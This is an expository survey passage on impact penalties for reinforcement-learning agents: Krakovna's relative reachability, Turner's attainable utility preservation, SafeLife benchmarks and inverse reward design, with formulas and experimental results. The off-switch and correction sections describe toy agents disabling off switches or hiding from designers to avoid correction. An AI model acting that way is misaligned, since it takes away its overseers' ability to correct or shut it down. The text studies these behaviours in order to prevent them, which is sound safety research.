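The deviation measure has to register a broken vase without a list of valuable objects. Krakovna and colleagues based theirs on reachability, the ease with which the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_{\pi}(x; y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. (This $R$ has two arguments and is not the reward function of the gridworlds.) If the agent can never get to $y$, the number of steps is infinite and the reachability is 0.

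With $\gamma_r = 1$, or undiscounted reachability, the formula gives the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$, regardless of the number of steps. With a slightly lower $\gamma_r$, reachability also decreases as the number of steps grows. Suppose the agent can mend a broken vase in ten steps. Undiscounted reachability gives no penalty for breaking it, because the agent can still restore the intact vase. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of the intact vase falls from 1 to $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, so breaking it carries a small penalty.

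Earlier work on safe exploration had often required that the agent remain able to return to its starting state. The corresponding deviation measure is unreachability:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

The penalty takes its highest value, 1, as soon as the agent can no longer reach the baseline state. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred therefore both give a penalty of 1. Krakovna and colleagues call this flaw insensitivity to magnitude. For example, once an agent that is cooking has broken the first egg, the penalty does not discourage it from also smashing the plates. In *AI Safety*, a blog post about the first version of the paper, Krakovna (2018) called this the "what the hell effect".

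The Box environment has the same problem in a less obvious form. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so the agent and the box can never both return to where they started. Unreachability is therefore 1 whichever way the agent pushes, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid the short route.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

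$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

For each state $s$, the formula compares how reachable $s$ is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. It counts any loss, treats any gain as zero, and averages over all $|S|$ states. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

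Empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues had considered, also measures how many states an agent can reach. But a penalty for losing empowerment would miss some damage because it depends only on the total. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The agent may be able to reach as many states as before, in which case its empowerment stays the same. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it penalizes the loss of every state that contains the sushi, and the new states with a vase on the belt do not offset that loss.

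Rollouts fit into the same formula. In place of $R(s_t; s)$, the designer uses the average reachability of $s$ along the rollout, with less weight on later steps:

$$RV_s(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}; s\big)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, though the agent could still save it until then. If we ignore travel time, the reachability of any state $s$ in which the vase is whole is 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on along this rollout, so its average is $1 - \gamma^2$. If the agent had left the vase on the table, the reachability would be 1 throughout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference between the two averages is about 0.98. Without rollouts, the difference would be 0.

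### A room with n vases

The paper's appendix works through an example of a room with two vases, where breaking one gives a penalty of 1/2. The paper does not include the calculation for $n$ vases, but it follows from the same formula and shows how the penalty grows.

Suppose a room contains $n$ vases that the agent can break but not mend, and that nothing else in it changes. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are $2^n$ states. With undiscounted reachability, all of them are reachable from the untouched room. After the agent has broken $k$ vases, those $k$ stay broken and only the other $n - k$ can vary, which leaves $2^{n-k}$ reachable states. The fraction it has lost is

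$$d_{RR} = \frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |

Relative reachability distinguishes two broken vases from one, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds about a thousandth. If $\beta$ is 10 and walking through a vase saves the agent one point, the penalty for the third vase is 1.25 points, so the agent goes around it. The penalty for the fourth is only 0.625, so the agent breaks it and every vase after it. The "what the hell effect" therefore returns after a few vases instead of after the first.

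The stepwise baseline does not help. The penalty for breaking the $k$-th vase is $2^{-k}$, so the total stays below 1. Unreachability does better if the agent breaks the vases one at a time, because each break makes the previous state unreachable and adds 1 to the penalty. It still fails in the Box environment, where a single push can do more or less damage.

The penalty for breaking a vase does not depend on how many vases are in the room, so breaking one of two incurs the same penalty as breaking one of a thousand. The object's value does not affect the penalty either. If one of the vases were a paper cup that the agent could crush, crushing it would also halve the number of reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people value some states much more than others, and suggested giving each state in the sum a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. These weights would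 make the measure depend on human values, though part of its appeal was that it did not need them.

### The experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability, and attainable utility, which is the measure used in AUP. They tested each measure with discounting ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) and without it, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also tested versions that counted only decreases, as in the formula above, and versions that counted changes in either direction.

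The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for each state and action, and updates the table after each step. It trained for 10,000 episodes. Its share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and for the last 1,000 it followed what it had learned. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. Krakovna and colleagues rescaled the hidden performance score so that 1 means the best behaviour and 0 means the bad behaviour that the environment tests for.

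For each penalty in each environment, the experimenters tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes. The failures are more convincing than the successes, because a penalty that failed did so at all eight values. A successful penalty used a weight chosen by looking at the hidden score, which is unavailable to a designer who does not know what the side effects will be.

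| Environment | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | safe | safe | safe |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | interferes | safe | safe |
| Vase | Unreachability, discounted | safe | offsets | safe |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | safe | safe | safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability, discounted | safe | offsets | safe |
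| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | safe | safe | safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | safe | offsets | safe |
| Box | Unreachability | box in corner | box in corner | box in corner |
| Box | Relative reachability | safe | safe | safe |

Attainable utility produced the same pattern of results as relative reachability in the Sushi and Box environments. In the Vase environment, the discounted version of attainable utility that penalized only decreases sometimes avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues attributed this to incomplete convergence.

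Krakovna and colleagues designed the Sushi and Vase environments to expose harm that penalties cause. An agent with no penalty had no incentive to misbehave in either, and it scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. Only the Box environment tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect, and there the agent with no penalty scored 0.

Unreachability avoids interference in the Sushi environment by accident. The belt keeps moving, so the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1, regardless of what happens to the sushi. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the results on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this arguably a success "for the wrong reason".

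The Vase results depend on what the penalty counts. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, because the agent can still let it break. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, a broken vase is a few steps further away than before, and the small penalty this adds at every step is enough to make the agent put the vase back. The agent also puts it back if the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, because saving the vase makes more states reachable than in the baseline.

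The forum summary concludes that interference and offsetting come from the baseline, though a suitable deviation measure can prevent them. It also concludes that the box ends up in the corner because of the deviation measure, and that no baseline can prevent this. The AUP team ran its own version of the comparison and got similar results, with one exception involving an off switch. This is some evidence that the pattern does not come from one team's code, although both teams used toy worlds.

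Across the three environments, relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did equally well with the plain inaction baseline if it penalized only decreases in reachability.

### The off switch

Side effects are mostly losses, which is a reason to penalize only decreases, but doing so worked badly in a fourth environment, taken from the AUP paper. There, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties let the agent disable the switch if they counted only decreases, while the agent left the switch alone if they counted all changes. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach nothing. Disabling the switch therefore gives the agent more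 options than the baseline, and a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage that gain.

Penalizing gains also has a drawback, because much of what people want from an agent is to make new things possible. A penalty on all changes discourages this more than a penalty on losses alone. For example, a robot that repairs a broken lift would incur a penalty for every floor it makes accessible.

Several things limit this result. With the starting state as the baseline, every penalty left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline, because their method of calculating rollouts assumes a world without chance, and this world involves chance. The result also does not carry over to the off-switch world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interruption freezes the agent in place instead of ending the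 episode. This difference suggests that small details of a toy world can determine whether a penalty looks safe.

### From gridworlds to larger worlds

Krakovna and colleagues did not present relative reachability as a complete solution. They thought a safe and useful agent must at least avoid interference, offsetting and insensitivity to magnitude, and they expected that other bad incentives might turn up. Krakovna had also pointed out in 2018 that people may care about some effects that leave every option open, and a measure of lost options cannot detect these effects.

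The first practical obstacle is size, because the exact formula needs the reachability of every state from every other. A room with 20 breakable vases has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states, counting only whether each vase is broken. In the experiments, the agent learned its reachability table from experience. It started with every state marked as unreachable from every other, and after each move it updated every pair of states that the move connected. For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states. They also defined a version that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Both ideas require the designer to decide which states are representative or similar, much as the earlier proposals required the designer to choose a distance measure.

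It can be hard to determine whether even one state is reachable from another. In *SecondChance*, a benchmark of how software agents recover from their own mistakes, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tried to establish for each of 129 errors whether any permitted sequence of actions could repair it. They had the code of the simulated environments and could restore the exact state after each error. They found a working repair for 57 errors and proved that 15 were beyond repair, but could not determine whether the other 57 were repairable.

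A second obstacle is the baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. In the experiments, the agent had a perfect simulator to compute it. Outside a gridworld, someone has to build that simulator, and language models are now an obvious candidate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games. Of the 135 resulting game models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those had exactly the same structure as the reference model.

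Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two sound models can divide the same situation into states differently. But relative reachability averages over states, so the penalty depends on which division the model uses. With one vase and two states, whole and broken, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2. If the model instead distinguishes nine places where the pieces might lie, and the agent can sweep them from one place to another, breaking the vase makes only one of ten states unreachable, and the penalty is 1/10.

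The last difficulty is that doing nothing can be disastrous. In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna listed as an open question whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad. The paper gives the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash at every point of the journey, and the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues noted that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

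## Attainable utility preservation, from small gridworlds to SafeLife (2019–2020)

Relative reachability measures impact by which states an agent can still reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead measured how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. They called this method attainable utility preservation (AUP), where "attainable utility" means the value of a state under some reward function.

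### Correcting the reward later

Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a game played in rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice before the agent optimizes the new version. The aim is for the agent to do well over the whole game as judged by the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. An early mistake therefore does little harm if the agent can still do the right thing later. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes some time, but one that breaks expensive equipment also hurts performance in later rounds, because correcting its reward function will not repair the equipment.

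The agent does not know the correct goal, so it cannot aim directly at keeping that goal achievable. Turner and colleagues proposed that it keep many other goals achievable instead. Damaging a machine makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves making something with it, and the correct goal is probably one of these. Even goals that seem unrelated often depend on the same time and resources. Someone who goes hiking, for example, can no longer get to the airport as quickly.

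The argument assumes that somebody will come back to correct the agent. Turner agreed when Filan raised this on AXRP, and added that an agent nobody corrects will keep doing an imperfect task, or a more modest version of it, indefinitely. Filan also asked why the penalty is based on the robot's abilities when a person suffers the loss. If a vase breaks, its owner can no longer display it, but AUP penalizes the breakage because the robot can no longer do anything with the vase. Turner answered that the robot's abilities and the person's are linked as long as people can redirect the robot, and that it is hard to specify everything a person could do. A robot's possible actions, by contrast, are already part of its program.

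### The formula

The designer supplies the task reward $R$ and a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each auxiliary reward, the agent learns the Q-values, $Q_i(s,a)$. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with a no-op:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a^{\text{noop}}) \right|$$

If the designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty would be ten times as large, although the goals would be the same. Turner and colleagues therefore divided it by a scaling term. When all the auxiliary rewards are positive, this can be the agent's total ability to pursue them after a no-op:

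$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a^{\text{noop}})$$

The agent then optimizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested reading $\lambda$, loosely, as the designer's view of how wrong the task reward might be.

The earlier example of the robot with the box and the vase can illustrate the calculation, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and two invented auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 point for every step in which the vase is whole. Its value is 10 if the robot does nothing and 1 if the robot walks into the vase now. The second gives 1 point for every step spent at a charging station three moves away. Its value is 7.29 if the robot moves towards the charger now and 6.56 if it waits a step first. If the vase stands between the robot and the charger, walking into it gives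 a penalty of $9 + 0.73 = 9.73$. Dividing by the scale of 16.56 and multiplying by a $\lambda$ of 0.67 gives a scaled penalty of 0.39. A step that brings the robot equally close to the charger but spares the vase has a scaled penalty of only 0.03.

The agent can learn the auxiliary values and the task together. After moving from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate for every auxiliary reward:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

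Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The agent makes the same update for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and uses the result to choose its actions. The penalty keeps shifting while the auxiliary estimates are changing, but Turner and colleagues proved that learning still converges in a finite world, under the usual assumptions for Q-learning.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. Suppose the designer provides one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 point on arrival and nothing otherwise. The most the agent can earn from a state $k$ steps away is then $\gamma^k$, which is also the score relative reachability gives that state. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this holds only if the agent cannot return to the state in the same episode, since it could otherwise collect the point repeatedly. To imitate relative reachability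 in their experiments, Turner and colleagues capped each value at 1. Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes gains.

### Gains in ability and the off switch

Penalizing an agent for gaining abilities helps its designers stay able to correct it. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent which can still pursue the correct goal is of little use if the designers can no longer give it that goal. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a factory robot to correct it, and the robot hides. Like disabling an off switch, hiding leaves the robot with more abilities than doing nothing would, so only a penalty that counts gains discourages it. Because the penalty also counts losses, the robot has no incentive to switch itself off when nobody else is about to.

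The one-step formula does not achieve this by itself. Turner and colleagues showed why with a world that switches the agent off unless it disables the off switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step in which the agent is on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, they value the two choices at the first step as follows:

$$Q(s_1, \text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250, \qquad Q(s_1, a^{\text{noop}}) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 249$$

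The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with being switched off, which is worth nothing. After scaling, with $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty of 1 becomes less than 0.003 points, far too little to deter an agent that earns 1 point for reaching its goal.

The two values are so close because a Q-value assumes the best behaviour after the first action. $Q(s_1, a^{\text{noop}})$ is therefore the value of waiting one step and then disabling the switch. The figure of 249 seems slightly too low. The agent is still on while it waits, so by the stated definition of the reward both values should be 250 and the penalty should be zero.

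Turner and colleagues fixed this with rollouts. If the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, it is still running, with a value of 250. If it does nothing throughout, it is off, with a value of 0, so the penalty is now 250.

Krakovna and colleagues criticized this version for comparing the two futures at a single moment, whereas their own rollouts average over all later steps. If this version's simulations stop after nine steps and a vase breaks at the tenth, the penalty does not count the breakage.

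On AXRP, Turner said he thought some versions of AUP would help a good deal in getting an agent to let people switch it off. He thought they would also help stop the agent from manipulating people into leaving it on, but only where manipulation was a way of gaining power. He did not claim that AUP makes an agent fully willing to accept correction.

### Five small worlds

The experiments used five gridworlds. Options is the Box environment, Correction is the world with the off switch, and Offset resembles the Vase environment. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points from a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

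The auxiliary rewards, 30 by default, each assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about boxes or people. "Model-free AUP" used the one-step penalty and learned by trial and error, exploring randomly for 4,000 episodes and then mostly acting on what it had learned for another 2,000. The agent called "AUP" used the auxiliary values that the model-free agent had learned, but it had a perfect model of the world, planned nine steps ahead and used rollouts. The other versions of AUP each changed one design choice.

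| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Model-free AUP | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
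| AUP, decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Model-free AUP failed Correction for the reason given above. The starting-state version also failed, even though it used rollouts, because the agent can still disable the switch at the start and so already has high auxiliary values.

Relative reachability failed in two gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues attributed this to the version they tested, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains as well. The gridworlds therefore give little reason to measure impact by goals rather than states. The stronger argument for AUP was that it needs less computation, because a designer can choose a few auxiliary rewards, whereas relative reachability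 compares every pair of states.

The scaling term gives designers a starting point for choosing $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scaling term, so finishing the task is worth $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering $\lambda$ from there until the agent does its job. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that designers who gradually lowered a penalty's weight might skip the safe and useful range without noticing. A known starting point helps, but the formula doesn't show when $\lambda$ is too low. In Options, small values brought the side effect back.

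The same arithmetic probably explains why full AUP did not disable the off switch. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the goal is worth only 0.33 points. Disabling the switch changes nearly all of the agent's auxiliary value, so it incurs a penalty of about 0.67.

The discount factor $\gamma$ also mattered. With a low $\gamma$, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even walking incurred a large penalty. With $\gamma$ very close to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn those values. The best setting in Options was about 0.996.

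### Why random goals worked

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues had reasoned that if different goals were largely unrelated, they would have to draw an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They took the result as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together.

A simplified case shows how this could happen. Under a random reward function, a patient agent goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. If an action puts half of all states out of reach, each random reward function has an even chance of losing its best state. With five such functions, the chance that at least one loses its best state is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, even if none of them has anything to do with boxes.

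Turner told AXRP that no formal explanation of the result existed in 2019, and that looking for one led to a theory of why agents with many different goals would seek power. That theory became part of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The simplified case also suggests that random goals would work badly in a large world. The best of $N$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is on average $N/(N+1)$. If an action puts nine-tenths of all states out of reach in a world with 100 states, the average value of the best reachable state falls from 0.990 to 0.909, a loss of about 8%. In a world with a million states, the loss is less than 0.001%, because the agent can nearly always find another state that is almost as good. Relative reachability would give a deviation of 0.9 in both worlds. Drawing more random goals does not help, because the scaled penalty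 is in effect an average over them.

To use AUP in a larger world, a designer therefore has to choose goals with more structure. Filan gave the example of air in a room, where people care about temperature and pressure but a random goal might concern the position of each molecule. Turner thought the auxiliary goals should use the same kinds of variables as the task reward, such as objects and their features. AUP still requires some human judgment about which variables matter, although the designer does not have to say which outcomes are good.

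### SafeLife

Each gridworld had dozens of states and one possible side effect, and the designers of a penalty could look at the test before choosing their method. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wanted a harder test that would not reward "safety by overfitting", so they built a game on top of Conway's Game of Life.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Under these rules, some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others spread in ways that are hard to predict. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 for each red cell it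 removes, and 1 for reaching the exit. A program can generate any number of random levels.

Green patterns are scattered among the goals. They earn the agent nothing, and many are so fragile that changing one cell can destroy the whole pattern. The agent can do this just by walking past, because the eight cells around it freeze instead of following the rules. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

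Wainwright and Eckersley calculate the side-effect score by comparing the finished level with a copy in which the agent did nothing for the same number of steps. Both versions then run for another 1,000 steps without interference, and the program records how often each square contains a green cell. This gives damage time to spread and averages out random variation. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, the measure Taylor and colleagues had used to illustrate low impact. Moving a green cell one square adds about 0.2, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and destroying it adds 1.

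Wainwright and Eckersley insisted that researchers use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells specifically, which a designer could already achieve with an explicit penalty. A penalty used in training must treat all colours alike.

They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, where the agent had to create patterns, an agent with no penalty achieved 48% of the maximum performance and had a normalized side-effect score of 0.35. A strong penalty reduced the side-effect score to 0.13 but also reduced performance to 27%. On levels with spawners, the penalty led to interference. In one set of these levels, a moderate penalty raised the disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because destroying new yellow cells brought the level closer to its starting state. When the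 agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty reduced its success rate from 64% to 7% without making it any safer.

Partnership on AI later worked with the machine-learning company Weights and Biases to turn the game into a public benchmark, *SafeLife*. In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley thought both relative reachability and AUP would need more research before they could work in worlds as large and changeable as the game's.

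### One number as a goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, so an agent could not learn the value of a reward function that gave each state its own random number. They instead used a single auxiliary reward produced by a neural network.

First, an agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected images of the screen. The program used these images to train an autoencoder that compressed each one to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had decided what a high or low value should mean.

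Next, a second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this reward from each situation. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while the auxiliary network stayed fixed. The reward was now

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \left| Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,a^{\text{noop}}) \right|$$

They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became severe. This version has no scaling term, so its $\lambda$ is not comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds. It also has no rollouts, so it uses the one-step penalty. That penalty had failed the Correction test, which involved an off switch, but none of the SafeLife tasks had one.

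The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but had no penalty. Of the four tasks, those called "append" reward the agent for keeping grey cells alive in the blue areas, and the one called "prune" rewards it for removing red cells. The table gives AUP's results relative to the unpenalized PPO agent.

| Task | Setting | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward |
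|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | no spawners | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | no spawners | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still | no spawners, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | spawners | 39% | 111% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects would always reduce performance. The results on append-still-easy and append-spawn show that it need not, at least for agents that are still far from optimal. On both tasks, AUP also reached the unpenalized agent's final reward in no more training steps than that agent needed, even counting the 1.1 million steps AUP first used for preparation. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty was guiding the agent in a way that made the task easier to learn. If so, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from preserving other goals.

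They tuned the method only on append-still-easy and then used the same settings for the other tasks, apart from some changes to the training schedule. This makes the append-spawn result more convincing, because that task is harder and its levels keep changing.

### How much the SafeLife result shows

The same study tested a simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state. An agent trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, and both did well on append-still-easy. But it earned less reward than AUP on all three tasks. On append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

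The simple penalty succeeds partly because of how SafeLife measures harm. In a level where nothing moves by itself, doing nothing leaves every green cell as it was at the start, so penalizing changes to cells is nearly the same as penalizing the harm measured by the hidden score. The penalty would do less well if the score distinguished reversible changes from irreversible ones.

AUP does make that distinction, and Turner and colleagues proved a limit on the penalty for reversible actions. If an agent can get from either of two situations to the other within $k$ steps, the values of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most

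$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, as in SafeLife, the difference is about 2 for a change that takes two steps to reverse and about 9 for one that takes ten, and it can approach 33 for an irreversible change. An AUP agent can therefore push a crate aside with little penalty, while the simple penalty applies to every square that has changed.

In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, since the theory suggests that more auxiliary goals should give better protection, as they had in the gridworlds. Using a longer, more detailed code for the screen usually made side effects worse too. They showed that goals based on a longer code were harder to learn, so the auxiliary values were probably less accurate. Replacing the autoencoder with a random formula applied to a low-resolution image cut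 side effects by 48% on append-spawn but helped only slightly on the other tasks, so the choice of goal evidently matters even when it is made without side effects in mind.

The main results come from agents tested on the same eight levels they trained on, so they don't show whether the agents learned to be careful in general or only how to get through those levels. Separate runs on append-still-easy partly answer this question. Side effects tended to increase as the number of training levels rose to 16, then 32, then a new level for every episode. But even the worst version of AUP had fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent trained on the same number of levels. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) reported side effects on levels its agents had not trained on. Its problem was easier in one respect, because it used SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate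 safety agent, while AUP did not have that information.

Those runs also show how uncertain the percentages are. With the default settings, AUP had just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment on the same task. In a blog post sharing the paper's title, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner noted that the results varied a great deal between sets of random levels. Turner could not explain why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task.

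The reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, were favourable overall but contained similar doubts. One reviewer called the work ground-breaking but thought it should count only as a proof of concept, not a thorough evaluation. Another observed that the learning curves of the different methods overlapped a good deal, and asked what a given reduction in the score would mean in a more realistic setting. In the final version, Turner and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score. This makes the score easier to interpret, but does not show how the method would treat real objects such as furniture or files.

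The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, still had to be set by trial and error. When Turner and colleagues raised its final value from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At still higher values it stopped moving altogether. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a paper on supervising newer systems, notes that AUP still lacks a principled way to choose $\lambda$, requires Q-values for every auxiliary goal, and gives no guarantee about how often an agent will violate a safety requirement.

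AUP also does nothing to prevent damage while the agent is still learning. In SafeLife, the random exploration at the start destroys only simulated patterns, but a robot that had to act at random for 100,000 steps in a real factory could injure people or break equipment.

Turner and colleagues mentioned two further obstacles. Some environments lack a no-op action, and an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, in which case it will not be penalized for the damage. In SafeLife the agent could walk to any pattern it might have destroyed, but many real systems affect people and places they will never encounter again.

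## Learning what to leave alone, and what can be undone (2017–2022)

An impact penalty contains no information about what people want, so it discourages welcome changes as well as harmful ones. While Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues refined such penalties, other researchers looked for evidence of people's preferences, and still others had the agent learn from experience which of its actions it could undo.

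### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive through it.

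Their method needs the stated reward, a model of the environment Alice had in mind, and a set of candidate true rewards. It assumes that Alice chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights in the stated reward and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be what the robot would encounter on average in Alice's environment if it followed the stated reward, such as the number of steps on grass. Then

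$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards, $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that would score every behaviour highly.

Alice's environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and the formula gives no information about the weight on lava. If the robot initially gave weights of −10, 0 and +10 equal probability, it still does. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximized expected reward would ignore the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case, scoring each step with whichever candidate weights give that step the lowest reward. Planning this way makes the robot cautious even with a symmetric prior, whereas the 2016 idea of reward uncertainty needed a lopsided one.

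In simple gridworlds where one feature marked lava, the robot reliably avoided it. It also did well when it had 50 raw sensor readings instead of a lava feature. Results were worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets. The inference was harder in that case because the robot considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the raw readings, and a reward based on the classifier's output is not such a sum.

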